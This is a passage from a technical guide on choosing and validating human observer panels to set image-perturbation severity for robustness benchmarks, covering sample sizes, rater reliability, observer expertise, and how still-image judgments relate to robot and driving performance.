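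The threshold from a pooled curve can differ from the average of individual thresholds, even when the curve is estimated perfectly. If people's blur thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the pooled curve is shallower than any individual's curve. In the running example, it reaches 75% correct at about 4.6 pixels, although the average person's threshold is 4.9. The pooled figure is the natural comparison for a network's accuracy, but a tester needs the individual thresholds to protect the people at the lower end.

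### Photographs are a sample too

Observers differ, and so do photographs. A bus that fills the frame may survive 10 pixels of blur, while a distant bird disappears at 2. If every observer judges the same M photographs, and we ignore the noise from individual trials, the variance of the mean threshold is roughly

σ²(observers) ÷ N + σ²(photographs) ÷ M

Suppose the thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 pixel between observers and 2 pixels between photographs. Twenty observers and ten photographs then give a standard error of 0.67 pixels for the mean threshold. Increasing the number of observers to 200 reduces this only to 0.64, while increasing the number of photographs to 100 instead reduces it to 0.30. A tester with ten photographs should therefore add photographs before recruiting more observers.

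Each observer needs to see only some of the images, so a study can cover a wide range of content without tiring anyone. Dolhasz and colleagues showed each observer 15 of their 300 photographs. Shen and colleagues used 2,000 images in each experiment, with five participants per image.

However, five answers per photograph give little information about any single photograph. If all five people name the object correctly, up to 45% of the population might still fail to, by the same bound as before. To show that at least 90% of people can name the object in a given photograph, a tester needs 29 correct answers out of 29. Applying "if a human can see it" to each of 1,000 photographs therefore takes 29,000 answers, compared with 5,000 for an average over the whole set.

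The photographs have to be a random sample of the pictures the tester will apply the limit to. If a designer picks ten attractive frames instead, the formula does not account for how those frames differ from the rest of the benchmark. To ensure that the sample includes difficult pictures, the designer can first divide the benchmark into groups, for instance by texture, brightness and size of the main object, and then sample from each group. If the panel judges every picture in a fixed benchmark, there is no error from sampling pictures, provided that the claim is only about that benchmark.

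### Reliable raters can be wrong together

For ratings, researchers often report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which measures how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the things people rated. For one rater, it is

ICC = V(items) ÷ [V(items) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

where V(items) is the variance between the items, V(raters) the variance due to some people being stricter than others, and V(rest) everything else, including inconsistency. Averaging over K raters divides the two unwanted parts by K. If one rater has a reliability of r, the reliability of the panel's average is

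K × r ÷ [1 + (K − 1) × r]

*Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for a task outside perturbation research. Ten experts watched videos of robots handling objects and graded the quality of each attempt from 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten, as the formula predicts.

The gap between the two figures can be much wider. If a single rater has an ICC of only 0.30, the average of ten still reaches 0.81. Readers of a paper that gives only the panel's figure can miss serious disagreement among the raters. A benchmark that uses average grades needs a reliable average, but a researcher who later asks one colleague to grade new pictures will get the reliability of one rater.

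The ICC also depends on how widely the items vary in quality. Suppose the five levels of a perturbation have true grades from 1 to 5, so that V(items) = 2, and the raters' disagreement adds a variance of 0.5. The ICC is then 0.80. If the same raters see only levels 2 to 4, V(items) drops to 0.67 and the ICC to 0.57, although the raters disagree no more than before. A high ICC from a study that mixes almost perfect pictures with ruined ones therefore does not show that raters can tell neighbouring levels apart. The robot videos also varied widely. In the fully annotated part of the collection, 37.4% of the attempts failed, and the experts knew which ones.

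Agreement among observers cannot reveal a mistake they all share. If they all sit too far from the screen, they may agree perfectly that a fine noise is invisible, and adding observers at the same distance would narrow the interval around the wrong answer. In the study by Liu and colleagues, ten experts followed one set of criteria and judged collisions from video, so all ten could miss a harmful contact that the camera did not capture. The researchers therefore say that the visible collisions are evidence about quality and not a complete safety certification. A tester can check for shared errors only with outside evidence, such as known correct answers, real recordings or a repeat of the experiment on other screens.

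### Planning the numbers

The calculations above fit into a procedure that a tester can follow before recruiting the main panel.

1. Write the claim as a sentence with a number in it, such as "at least 90% of drivers can name at least 75% of the objects at this blur". This settles whether the study has to estimate an average, a share of people or a result for each picture, and which people and pictures it should sample.
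2. Decide how large an error is acceptable, such as half a pixel if the levels are one pixel apart.
3. Run a pilot with about ten observers and several dozen photographs, and estimate the variation between people, between photographs and within a person. A pilot of this size gives only rough values. If the ten thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 pixel, after correction for measurement noise, the true value could easily lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8.
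4. Choose enough trials to make the within-person part small compared with the differences between people. In the blur example, 75 trials each bring it down to a quarter of the between-person variance. A margin of half a pixel for the mean then takes about 22 observers, or nearly three times as many if the standard deviation is really 1.8. For a claim about a share of people, use the numbers for panels with no objector or one.
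5. Choose the number of photographs from their own variation, and draw them at random from the intended test set. Give each observer a different selection if the full set is too long for one session.
6. Simulate the whole experiment with the pilot's values, analyse the artificial answers in the way planned for the real ones, and check the width of the intervals. Baker and colleagues offer an online tool that shows the trade-off between observers and trials, but it does not include variation between photographs.
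7. Fix the size of the panel and the rules for excluding people in advance. If attention checks usually remove a fifth of participants, 28 recruits will leave about 22. Do not repeat the study until a panel is unanimous. If 20% of people would object, a panel of 14 has only a 4% chance of containing no objector, but a researcher who tries three such panels has a 13% chance of finding a unanimous one.
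8. Publish one row per answer, with codes for the observer and the photograph, so that others can recalculate the intervals for a different claim.

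## Who the observers should be

A large enough panel can still consist of the wrong people. Suppose a designer adds crisp water droplets to a street scene to simulate rain on a camera lens. Thirty drivers may well find the picture convincing, but a camera engineer would object that a drop on a lens focused on the road can only appear as a soft smear. The engineer, however, can't judge any better than the drivers whether a person could still drive with that view.

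### Four kinds of experience

An "expert" observer can be someone who has practice at perceptual experiments, understands image processing, knows the sensor, or has experience with the task. Each kind of expertise improves a person's judgment of some claims but biases it on others.

People experienced in perceptual experiments judge by a consistent standard and rarely press the wrong key, which makes them a good choice for measuring a detection threshold or the shape of a perceived-strength scale. But practice also makes people better at noticing faint changes, so a threshold measured on them is probably too low for everyone else.

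Observers who know image processing can help establish whether the software did what its designer intended, but they are biased towards faults that do not affect the task. For example, JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. An experienced compression engineer will spot the blocks in a plain sky and may call the picture badly damaged, although a driver needs to see the car ahead and can ignore the sky.

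Observers who know the sensor are better able to judge whether a perturbation looks realistic and how strong it can get on a real device. Lay observers may accept crisp droplets on the lens because they have no reason to think about where the lens is focused. But an engineer's judgment is biased by the devices she knows. She may reject noise that a cheaper camera produces every night, or overestimate how common a fault is because her job is to repair faulty units.

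Experience with the task, such as driving or operating a robot remotely, helps observers judge whether an image still contains what the task requires. However, experienced observers also fill gaps with what they expect to see. A driver may report a stop sign in fog because they would expect one at that junction. An operator who has worked for years with poor video links may also accept images too degraded for a newcomer to use.

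A test with known answers reduces the influence of expectation. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends "Tumbling E" eye charts for measuring the visual acuity of search-and-rescue robots. The operator views the chart through the robot's camera and screen and says which way each E points. Experience with the job does not help the operator guess, because every direction is equally likely. A tester could place such a chart in a scene, add the perturbation and measure how much detail the operator can still see.

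### Experts and lay observers

BT.500 (ITU, 2023) allows both expert and non-expert observers, depending on the purpose of the test. It defines an expert as someone who knows the artefacts that the system under test may introduce, so a specialist in video compression counts as a non-expert when judging synthetic fog.

A separate standard, ITU's *Subjective assessment of video quality using expert viewing protocol* (2017), describes tests with fewer viewers, all experts in the relevant kind of video processing. A small expert panel is a reasonable way to find processing faults quickly, but it cannot show how many ordinary viewers would notice them. The first edition, ITU (2016), already had a section on the terms of use and another on the limitations of such results.

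The online study of altered photographs by Fazlija and colleagues allows a rough comparison between researchers who prepare pictures and people who see them for the first time. To test whether participants understood the task, the researchers picked 35 unaltered photographs and used an online editor to make altered versions with strong noise, filters and inconsistent colours. They later dropped as too difficult any original that participants had mistaken for an altered picture at least three times, which removed 12 of the 35.

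For the main study, the researchers selected 2,966 photographs by hand, partly because the pictures had no apparent modifications. Participants rated them on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the average was 0.87, slightly below "probably real". This is good evidence that viewers may not share a researcher's impression of a picture. It does not isolate the effect of expertise, because the researchers knew where the pictures came from, while the participants were looking for alterations.

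Most perturbation studies recruit only one kind of observer. Mohamed and Huang used non-experts and Shen and colleagues used crowd workers, so neither study can show how engineers would have answered. A fair comparison would show engineers and non-experts the same images, including clean ones, and hide the settings from both groups. Without clean images, experts who are only more willing to report damage would appear to be better at seeing it.

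### How studies recruit their panels

Mohamed and Huang deliberately chose 22 participants with ordinary visual intuition and no expertise in computer vision. That suits a claim about how fog looks to the public. The participants had no special knowledge of how fog scatters light, so their strong preference for Mohamed and Huang's fog is a judgement of appearance.

They report no test of colour vision and no display settings. This matters because one way their simulator improves on the older fog is by removing blue and green tints. A laptop's warm night-time filter, for example, would hide some of the blue and could have made the older fog look better than it was.

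The screening tests that Shen and colleagues gave their crowd workers can remove people who are not trying, but they don't make the remaining workers representative of drivers or robot operators.

Fazlija and colleagues describe their screening in the most detail. They recruited through Prolific, a service that supplies paid participants, and admitted only people who had declared that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. Everyone then had to pass three checks:

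- *Colour vision.* Participants had to read five pictures of coloured dots correctly, including one with no digit.
- *Comprehension.* They had to find the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass 11% of the time.
- *Attention.* Six special items appeared among the pictures in the main study. Three were heavily damaged photographs that nobody should call real, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Participants who failed two or more were out. Someone clicking at random would survive this check less than 1% of the time.

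In the first two experiments, Fazlija and colleagues invited 223 people and kept the results of 135. They excluded 27 people for failing the colour test, 30 for failing the comprehension check and 9 for failing the attention check. The other 22 left early or had technical problems. The number of failures on the colour test is surprising, because all the participants had said that they were not colour-blind. The researchers suspect that some of them were not paying attention, because many participants never chose the option "I don't see a digit".

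Screening like this changes the population that the results describe. The comprehension check removes people who are bad at spotting alterations, so the remaining panel is probably better at it than the public. This makes a test of whether a change is invisible stricter, which is safe. A similar check makes a test of whether content is recognisable too lenient. If the tester drops everyone who struggles to name blurred objects, the remaining observers will recognise objects through more blur than the public can, and the tester will set the limit too high.

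The pool was also young, with a median age of 29, compared with 40 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. South Africans were overrepresented, and people from Asia, the Americas and Oceania were underrepresented. Younger and older participants rated the pictures somewhat differently, but no age group's ratings would have overturned the main result. The same pool would be less suitable for judging synthetic snow or headlight glare, because people in warm countries see little snow and older people have more trouble with glare.

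### When designers approve their own work

In author inspection, researchers look at their own output and decide whether it is acceptable. This needs no recruitment and can expose gross errors that a metric misses. Mohamed and Huang, for example, found the misplaced sky by looking at the output, although the program that had misplaced it had the better error figures.

The designers of a perturbation are poor judges of whether it hides content. Someone who has looked at a clean street scene fifty times while adjusting the fog knows where the cyclist is, and will go on "seeing" him in fog that hides him from everyone else. Designers also know which setting they are looking at and have usually spent weeks making it look right. Several designers who adjusted it together will have the same biases, so their agreement adds little evidence.

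A blind check can test the designers' judgement. Suppose the designers review 40 settings, reject 20, and then show all 40, unlabelled and in random order, to people who had no part in the work. If these outsiders approve 18 of the 20 accepted settings and 4 of the 20 rejected ones, their answers support the designers' choices. If they approve 17 of the rejected ones, the designers have rejected settings that other people find acceptable. This disagreement would go unnoticed if the outsiders saw only the accepted settings.

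### Choosing levels and testing them

A domain expert who chooses severity levels answers a different question from an observer who judges the resulting pictures. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a testing program that runs a system on inputs with one or two perturbations at a time and uses the results to predict accuracy under three or four. The program relies heavily on domain experts having already chosen perturbations and severity levels that match the conditions of use, and it does not check whether they have.

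The expert's choice is a claim about what will happen to the system. Arif and colleagues note, for example, that the range of a zoom perturbation may depend on the camera's focal range, which an engineer can look up but an observer cannot see in a picture. In their test on street photographs, they used five of the ten levels in an existing tool, with enlargements from 1.5 to 6 times. A level may pass an expert's check and fail an observer's, or the reverse, because a specialist in car cameras could say whether any camera in use would enlarge a scene sixfold, while observers could say whether they can still find the cars.

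Experts also tend to think about one perturbation at a time. Four perturbations at six settings each, including "off", give 1,296 combinations, and 1,125 of them have at least three perturbations switched on. An expert who accepts level 4 blur and level 4 contrast separately has not accepted them together, or combined with noise and compression.

To flag implausible combinations, Arif and colleagues use an image-quality metric called KID, which compares the features of altered pictures with those of the originals. On one of their image tasks, they judged by inspection that scores up to about 0.06 were generally acceptable. On another, they could identify some pictures but not others with the same score, and a few pictures with worse scores were easier to identify. They conclude that the right cutoff depends on the data, the perturbations and the application, and that choosing it takes domain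 expertise. Experts can settle whether a combination will occur, but asking independent observers to name what they see would better test whether the pictures are identifiable.

### Eyesight, screens and instructions

Observers with the right background can still misjudge a picture they cannot see properly. According to Fora Soft's summary of BT.500, observers must read the 20/30 line of an eye chart without a mistake, with glasses if they need them, and pass an Ishihara test for colour vision, in which a number is hidden among coloured dots. About one man in twelve has some colour vision deficiency.

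Observers who pass an eye-chart test can still differ widely in acuity. DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2024), part of the standard for medical images, bases the reference value of 20/20 on a letter five arc-minutes high, with strokes one arc-minute wide, and notes that normal eyesight is often better, up to 20/10. Someone who can just read the 20/30 line needs strokes of 1.5 arc-minutes, while someone with 20/10 needs only 0.5. Both pass, but they may disagree about whether fine noise is visible, so recording each person's acuity is more useful than recording only that they passed.

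Which observers to exclude depends on the claim. Colour-blind observers muddy the results of a study on whether people with normal colour vision can see a colour change. But colour-blind people also drive, so a study that claims "drivers can recognise this sign" has to include them.

Screen size and viewing distance matter as much as eyesight. *Modeling Perceived Quality on 8K VVC Video* (2024) tested compressed video under seven combinations of screen size (31.5 to 85 inches) and viewing distance (0.75 to 3 times the screen's height).

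According to *Modeling Perceived Quality on 8K VVC Video*, such viewing conditions affect perceived quality. Neighbouring pixels of an 8K picture are about one arc-minute apart at the eye at the shortest distance and about a quarter of that at the longest, so noise in single pixels would blend into grey.

Experimenters have less control over viewing conditions in online studies. Fazlija and colleagues admitted only desktop and laptop users and told them to set the screen to full brightness, switch off blue-light filters and preferably take off tinted glasses. Screen resolution still varied. A tester who needs to know the displayed size of the picture can ask participants to resize an on-screen rectangle until it matches a bank card, but must still guess the viewing distance.

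Viewing time should also match the claim. Fazlija and colleagues let participants set their own pace. Participants spent about 6 seconds on each picture in most experiments, but more than 8 with the two most convincing attacks, so their ratings do not show what people would notice at a glance.

Training makes lay observers slightly expert. Fazlija and colleagues showed participants examples of filters, noise, odd colours and sharpened edges. They also explained that the real photographs dated from the early 2000s and that indoor lighting can make a picture yellowish. Without this explanation, participants might have mistaken an old camera's colours for an alteration. However, the panel's results describe people who had this training.

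The other pictures in a session also shift observers' standards, as they do with quality grades. Real photographs from the same collection averaged 1.03 when shown with the most obvious altered pictures and 0.59 when shown with the most convincing ones. This 0.44 gap is more than twice the study's 0.2 tolerance for invisibility, though some of it may be because different people took part in each experiment.

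Rules for excluding observers should remove those who are careless and keep those who merely disagree with the panel. BT.500's rule for ratings does this fairly well. For each picture, the tester counts a grade as an outlier if it lies more than two standard deviations from the panel's average, or about 4.5 standard deviations if the grades do not roughly follow a normal curve. The tester excludes an observer if more than 5% of their grades are outliers and these fall about equally above and below the average. In 100 grades, an observer with six outliers above and four below is excluded, while one with ten below stays because they are consistently severe. A severe observer may be right about the droplets, and may be the only camera engineer on the panel.

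### Five robotics researchers say yes

Suppose five researchers from one robotics laboratory, two of whom wrote the code, review perturbations for an indoor delivery robot. They spend an hour looking at projected images of eight perturbations, at three levels each, on ten frames from the robot's camera. This gives them 15 seconds for each of the 240 images. A caption gives the perturbation and its level. Asked whether each setting is reasonable for testing the robot, all five say yes every time.

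The result applies only to these five people. They are not a random sample of robotics researchers, and they share a laboratory, a robot and probably a view of what a hard test looks like. Excluding the two designers leaves three independent opinions. Even if those three were a random sample, up to 63% of such researchers could still object. The result is not evidence about remote operators, sensor engineers or the people who will meet the robot in a corridor.

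The judgement is equally narrow. Each setting seemed acceptable on these ten frames, on this projector, to people who knew what it was meant to show. The captions told the observers what to look for, so they did not test visibility. They walk through the corridor every day, so they could not test whether a stranger would recognise its contents. They saw no real recordings of a dirty lens or a dark room to compare with the synthetic ones, and they did not have to judge whether level 2 of blur looks as strong as level 2 of noise.

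The same five people could contribute more if they divided the work. Whoever knows the camera best could compare the synthetic noise with real recordings from it and write down a plausible range. Those who have driven the robot remotely could list what an operator must see, such as door frames, steps and feet. People from outside the laboratory could then try to find these things in the perturbed frames.

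If the only validation was an hour spent viewing frames on a projector, the paper can still report it accurately. ITU asks every test report to describe the observers as fully as possible, and here one sentence is enough: "Five robotics researchers from our laboratory, including two who designed the perturbations, viewed ten labelled frames per setting and considered every setting reasonable for testing this robot."

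## What the calibration establishes for robots and vehicles

The delivery robot in the last example needs more than recognisable pictures. It has to follow a corridor, stop for people and hand over a parcel. It is an *embodied system*, an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world or in a simulation of it. Testers of such systems often have only a check on still images to support their choice of perturbations. To get from that check to a verdict on the robot, they need a chain of inferences:

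1. Observers could name the object in a perturbed still image.
2. So the robot's video still shows the object well enough.
3. So the robot's sensors together still supply the information it needs.
4. So the robot can work out where the object is and how to touch it.
5. So the robot can finish the task even though its own errors change what it senses next.
6. So a failure under this perturbation is a weakness of the robot.

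The observers' answers support only the starting point. Every later step depends on an assumption that may be wrong, because a robot may have less or more information than the observers had.

### From a still image to video

A video can contain information that no single frame has. If the noise changes randomly from frame to frame and nothing moves, averaging n frames divides its standard deviation by √n, so 16 frames reduce it to a quarter. A control program that uses several frames could therefore cope with static that makes each frame unreadable. A drop of water on the lens stays on the same pixels, so averaging does not remove it, but driving forward shifts the scene behind the drop and exposes what it hid.

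NavTrust, the indoor-navigation benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, includes a perturbation that randomly replaces whole camera frames with black. Nobody could name anything in a black frame, so a panel that judged single frames would have rejected this perturbation. Yet it did not lower the success rate of L3MVN, a navigation program that also uses depth images.

When a perturbation starts also matters. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied *vision-language-action models*, control programs that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. These programs plan a short series of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again from a new picture. In simulated tests, the perturbation began 30% to 70% of the way through a task. At that moment, the unused part of the last plan differed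 from what the program would have done with a clear picture by about half as much as the new plan did.

Lee and colleagues used these leftover plans to retrain the program during the run. For one program, SmolVLA, this raised the average success rate under five perturbations from 43.9% to 53.2%. When the perturbation was present from the start, the program had no clean plan to use, and the method hardly helped. The harm a perturbed frame does can therefore depend on the frames before it.

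Video can also be harder than a still image. A robot may need a sharp view only in the half second before it closes its gripper. If the blur comes then, it doesn't help that observers could recognise the object in most other frames.

### From one camera to several sensors

Observers usually judge one colour picture, while a robot may combine several cameras with a depth sensor and readings of its own position. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested a simulated robot that had to drive to given coordinates with the help of a compass and a position sensor. With a colour camera but no depth sensor, the robot succeeded in 98.8% of runs on clean pictures and 33.6% when simulated dirt and water covered parts of the lens. With a clean depth sensor added, it succeeded in 98.9% of the runs with the dirty lens. But mud that hits the camera may also hit the depth sensor next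 to it, so a tester has to decide which sensors fail together.

A program can be robust to perturbations of one sensor and fragile to perturbations of another. VLFM was the most robust of the seven programs in NavTrust when only the colour pictures were perturbed, keeping 94% of its clean success rate on average. But depth noise reduced its success rate to zero, while the same noise lowered WMNav's only from 55% to 49% and ETPNav's from 56% to 53%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WMNav lost little because it makes its decisions mainly from colour pictures. But ETPNav chooses its next waypoints from depth alone and lost even less, so a program's reliance on depth is not enough to predict how it will respond to depth noise.

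The same severity level can describe different tests, depending on which cameras are perturbed. LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, perturbs only the external camera's image. Lee and colleagues apply its perturbations to the robot's wrist camera too, because a change such as different lighting would affect both cameras. A panel that sees only the external image would give both versions the same rating, although the robot in the original version still has an unperturbed close-up from its wrist camera.

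### From naming a cup to grasping its handle

Suppose a robot has to lift a dark cup by its handle from a bright table. The camera image is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel covers 2 millimetres at the cup's distance. The cup's body is 40 pixels wide, the gap between the body and the handle is 10 pixels wide, and the handle is 4 pixels wide. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the cup and handle are at 0.2 and the table is at 0.8.

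Now blur the picture with a Gaussian blur that has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Each new pixel is a weighted average of its surroundings, so if we treat the handle as a long vertical strip,

brightness = 0.8 − 0.6 × (share of the weight that falls on the cup or handle)

In the middle of the cup's body, this share is almost 100%, so the brightness stays at 0.20. In the middle of the opening it is 28%, which gives a brightness of 0.63, and in the middle of the handle it is 32%, which gives 0.61. The difference between the opening and the handle has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.02, and a little sensor noise would hide what remains.

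Most observers would probably still choose "cup" from a list of 16 everyday objects, since the large dark body is intact and stands on a table. The robot, however, has to put a finger 1 centimetre wide through a 2-centimetre opening. That leaves 5 millimetres, or 2.5 pixels, on each side, where the picture no longer shows an edge. If the visible part of the handle is 25 pixels high, it covers 100 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%, so losing it would hardly change a measure of damage averaged over the whole picture.

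With a wider gripper, the robot could grasp the cup by its body and succeed despite the same blur. The detail a robot needs from the image therefore depends on its gripper and its plan as well as on the object.

Distance raises a similar problem. A robot with two cameras side by side can calculate distance as

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

where the shift is the number of pixels by which an object moves between the two pictures. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a gap of 6 centimetres, a cup 60 centimetres away shifts by 50 pixels. An error of one pixel in the shift changes the calculated distance by 1.2 centimetres. At 3 metres the shift is only 10 pixels, and the same error amounts to about 30 centimetres. Observers who correctly say "cup" at both distances tell the tester nothing about this error.

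*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can often locate an object roughly without locating it exactly. It tests general vision-language models on difficult pictures of scenes in which robots might work. For some questions, the model has to draw a box around an object. The score is the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. GPT-5.5 scored at least 0.5 on 80.3% of these boxes, but at least 0.95 on only 15.0%.

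For a box as wide as the cup's body (40 pixels), a sideways error of 13 pixels still gives a score of 0.51. That is 2.6 centimetres on the cup, more than enough to miss the handle. A score of 0.95 allows an error of only one pixel, so small errors in the reference boxes may explain some of the failures. The figures come only from difficult pictures, so they don't show how much of the gap the difficult conditions caused.

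### From watching to acting

An observer's mistake on one picture does not change which picture comes next, but a robot that misjudges a picture moves to the wrong place and takes its next picture from there.

Suppose a robot drifts 1 centimetre to the side every second and corrects a fraction k of its distance from the middle of the corridor. The distance stops growing when the correction equals the drift:

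distance from the middle = 1 centimetre ÷ k

With a clear picture and k = 0.5, the robot settles 2 centimetres off the middle. If blur weakens its steering correction, so that k = 0.1, it settles 10 centimetres off, which may be enough to hit a door frame. The drift per second is the same in both cases, and a test on separate pictures might show only a somewhat weak correction.

In the study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, robots collided more often under blur or noise, and more often still when their steering also drifted. They also didn't get as close to their targets, even when only the images were perturbed.

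Small changes can also alter the outcomes of individual runs without changing the average, so a tester who compares only averages can miss their effect. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired every perturbed run with a clean run that had the same starting position, objects and random seed. A program called GR00T N1.5 carried out simulated kitchen tasks, such as washing lettuce. Turning the external camera by up to 2 degrees did not change the success rate, but 8 of the 80 pairs had different outcomes, with four successes becoming failures and four failures becoming successes.

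Acting can also help the robot, which can move closer to a blurred object, look from another side or retry a grasp. Observers who saw only one fixed picture had none of these options, so their failure to name the object does not prove that the task is impossible.

### How embodied benchmarks choose severity

Few embodied benchmarks use human observers to set perturbation strength, and none of those below uses a panel to measure how strong the perturbations look or at what strength people begin to fail.

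| Benchmark | Basis for strength | Human involvement | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNav (2021) | Highest of five levels | No panel reported | Damage one might expect on a real robot |
| NavTrust | 0.5 or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 | No panel reported | Significant but realistic damage |
| LIBERO-Plus levels, as reused by Lee and colleagues | Level 5 in a table of settings | No panel reported in the later study | Same settings as the earlier benchmark |
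| RoboStressBench | Categories without graded levels | Six trained annotators | Difficulty is visible and the task still makes sense |
| RoboCasa-Shift | Three levels, fixed before any test of a control program | Inspection by eye, number of people not given | Pictures are valid and levels are in order within each type |

RobustNav took four of its seven visual perturbations from ImageNet-C, along with their five severity levels, which were not based on human observers' judgments. NavTrust also adapts perturbations from ImageNet-C, and Jiang and colleagues cite RobustNav as a precedent for their choice of strength. But RobustNav's main results are for the highest level, so they do not justify choosing a level in the middle of the scale. These strengths have become familiar through repeated use, but no one has tested them on people.

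The level numbers in the settings that Lee and colleagues took from LIBERO-Plus give little information about how much worse an image looks. Fog strength rises evenly, from 1.5 at level 3 to 2.5 at level 5 and 3.5 at level 7. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, moving them by up to 2, 3 and 4 pixels at the same levels, but it repeats the shuffling three times at level 3 and only twice at levels 5 and 7. Observers could check whether level 5 looks worse than level 3, and by how much.

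Wu and colleagues made the most use of human judgement. Of the 7,183 examples in RoboStressBench, 2,927 came from existing collections, 1,660 from new photographs and 2,596 from image generators. The researchers prompted the generators to add one difficulty, such as glare or clutter, and change nothing else. Six annotators, all with some background in the field, checked that the intended difficulty was visible, that the question still made sense and that the answer was correct. These checks protect the labels well, but they can't show whether a newcomer would find the object, because the annotators knew what to look for.

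The best of the 16 models in RoboStressBench answered 58.1% of the questions correctly. On pairs of clean and edited pictures, the Qwen3.6 models' accuracy fell from 64.3% on the clean pictures to 40.1% on the edited ones. The Molmo2 models' accuracy fell only from 12.2% to 11.5%, because they got so few right on the clean pictures. The comparison includes no human score. Wu and colleagues state that the benchmark's questions do not fully test how a robot behaves when its actions change the scene.

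RoboCasa-Shift has the most careful procedure for fixing levels in advance. Wang and colleagues took three starting situations from each of four tasks and made one clean and 12 altered versions of each, for 156 records in total. Software checked that the scenes had loaded properly and that only the intended factor had changed, and a person inspected sheets of the resulting pictures. The researchers ran the control program only after these checks, so they could not pick levels that gave dramatic results.

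Wang and colleagues call the severity levels "calibrated", but their calibration concerns the simulation and did not use human judgments to match the levels. They say that two perturbations at the same level may differ in strength, and that the check does not guarantee that the tasks remain possible.

### Equally visible damage can have unequal effects

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the effect of the same perturbations on a classifier and on robots with a colour camera. These are the success rates with each perturbation at its highest level:

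| Perturbation | Naming photographs | Driving to coordinates | Finding an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 98.8% | 31.1% |
| Low light | 35.8% | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Motion blur | 10.1% | 95.7% | 10.6% |
| Defocus blur | 9.4% | 75.9% | 5.0% |
| Speckle noise | 7.8% | 67.4% | 9.0% |
| Dirt and water on the lens | 19.7% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

Motion blur ruined the classifier's accuracy but barely affected the robot's ability to drive to known coordinates. It cut the success rate for finding an object by two thirds, because that task requires the robot to recognise the object. In another test, low light and a dirty lens did almost equal damage to an object detector, lowering its score from 62.9 to 6.6 and 8.0 respectively. For the robot driving to coordinates, low light was nearly harmless, while a dirty lens was the worst perturbation in the table. If even a machine's difficulty in recognising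 objects is a poor predictor of its difficulty in driving, people's difficulty in recognising them is unlikely to be a reliable one.

Which perturbation does more harm can also depend on the program. At level 5, Lee and colleagues found that fog lowered SmolVLA's success rate from 71.5% to 46.0%, while glass blur lowered it only to 56.5%. For GR00T N1.7, fog lowered the rate only from 81.5% to 78.0%, while glass blur lowered it to 40.0%. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the reversal. Robots can respond in opposite ways to perturbations that a panel has matched perfectly, just as networks respond differently to noises that affect people alike.

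In RoboCasa-Shift, the success rate fell from 73.8% on clean pictures to 55.0% when the blur had a standard deviation of 1 pixel, 22.5% at 2 pixels and zero at 4 pixels. At 4 pixels, all 59 runs that had succeeded with clean pictures failed before completing the first part of their task. Dimming the lights to 40% of their normal strength lowered the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most people would notice that dimming at once but might miss the 1-pixel blur, which lowered the rate by 18.8 points, although Wang and colleagues did not measure what people notice.

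They also report that turning the camera by up to 10 degrees did less damage than turning it by up to 6. This is weak evidence of a reversal, since the difference is only four of 80 runs. Their results also come from a single program, because the other two they tried almost never completed the tasks even with clean pictures.

### Success rates can hide changes in behaviour

A robot can behave worse under a perturbation and still finish its task. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to put a bowl on a plate. After a change in camera angle, the arm drops the bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate, which the test counts as a success.

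One study compared successful runs with and without LIBERO-Plus perturbations. Under changed camera angles, two programs had almost the same success rate on one set of tasks, 69.7% for π0.5 and 68.0% for VLANeXt. But π0.5 took 22.5% longer than with the normal view, and its gripper opened and closed 37.8% more. For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2% and 2.5%.

Sensor noise and blur produced a similar mismatch. On another set of tasks, the success rate of π0.5 fell only from 99.4% to 95.6%, but its most abrupt movements became about 20% more abrupt. That matters for the safety of people near the arm and for wear on its joints.

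Across 63 combinations of program, task set and perturbation, the more the success rate fell, the more gripper movement tended to change (rank correlation 0.56). A tester can therefore predict some of the change in behaviour from the success rate, but far from all of it. Higham and colleagues measured only successful runs, which leaves out the worst behaviour. If a perturbation turns clumsy successes into failures, the remaining successes may even look smoother.

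In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. This driving model predicts a vehicle's path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation. With clean images, the predicted path was on average 2.00 metres from the recorded one. The table shows how much four of their eight perturbations added to that distance.

| Perturbation | Added average error | Explanation changed | Path change above 5 m |
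|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Heavy fog, visibility about 100 m | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Strongest noise | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Judging by the formula, the figure of 5 metres is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all 64 points of the path. If every point moved equally, each would move 5 ÷ √64, or about 0.6 metres, which is enough to matter in a narrow lane. The average error can stay the same despite such changes, because a path that moves from one side of the recorded route to the other may be just as far from it as before.

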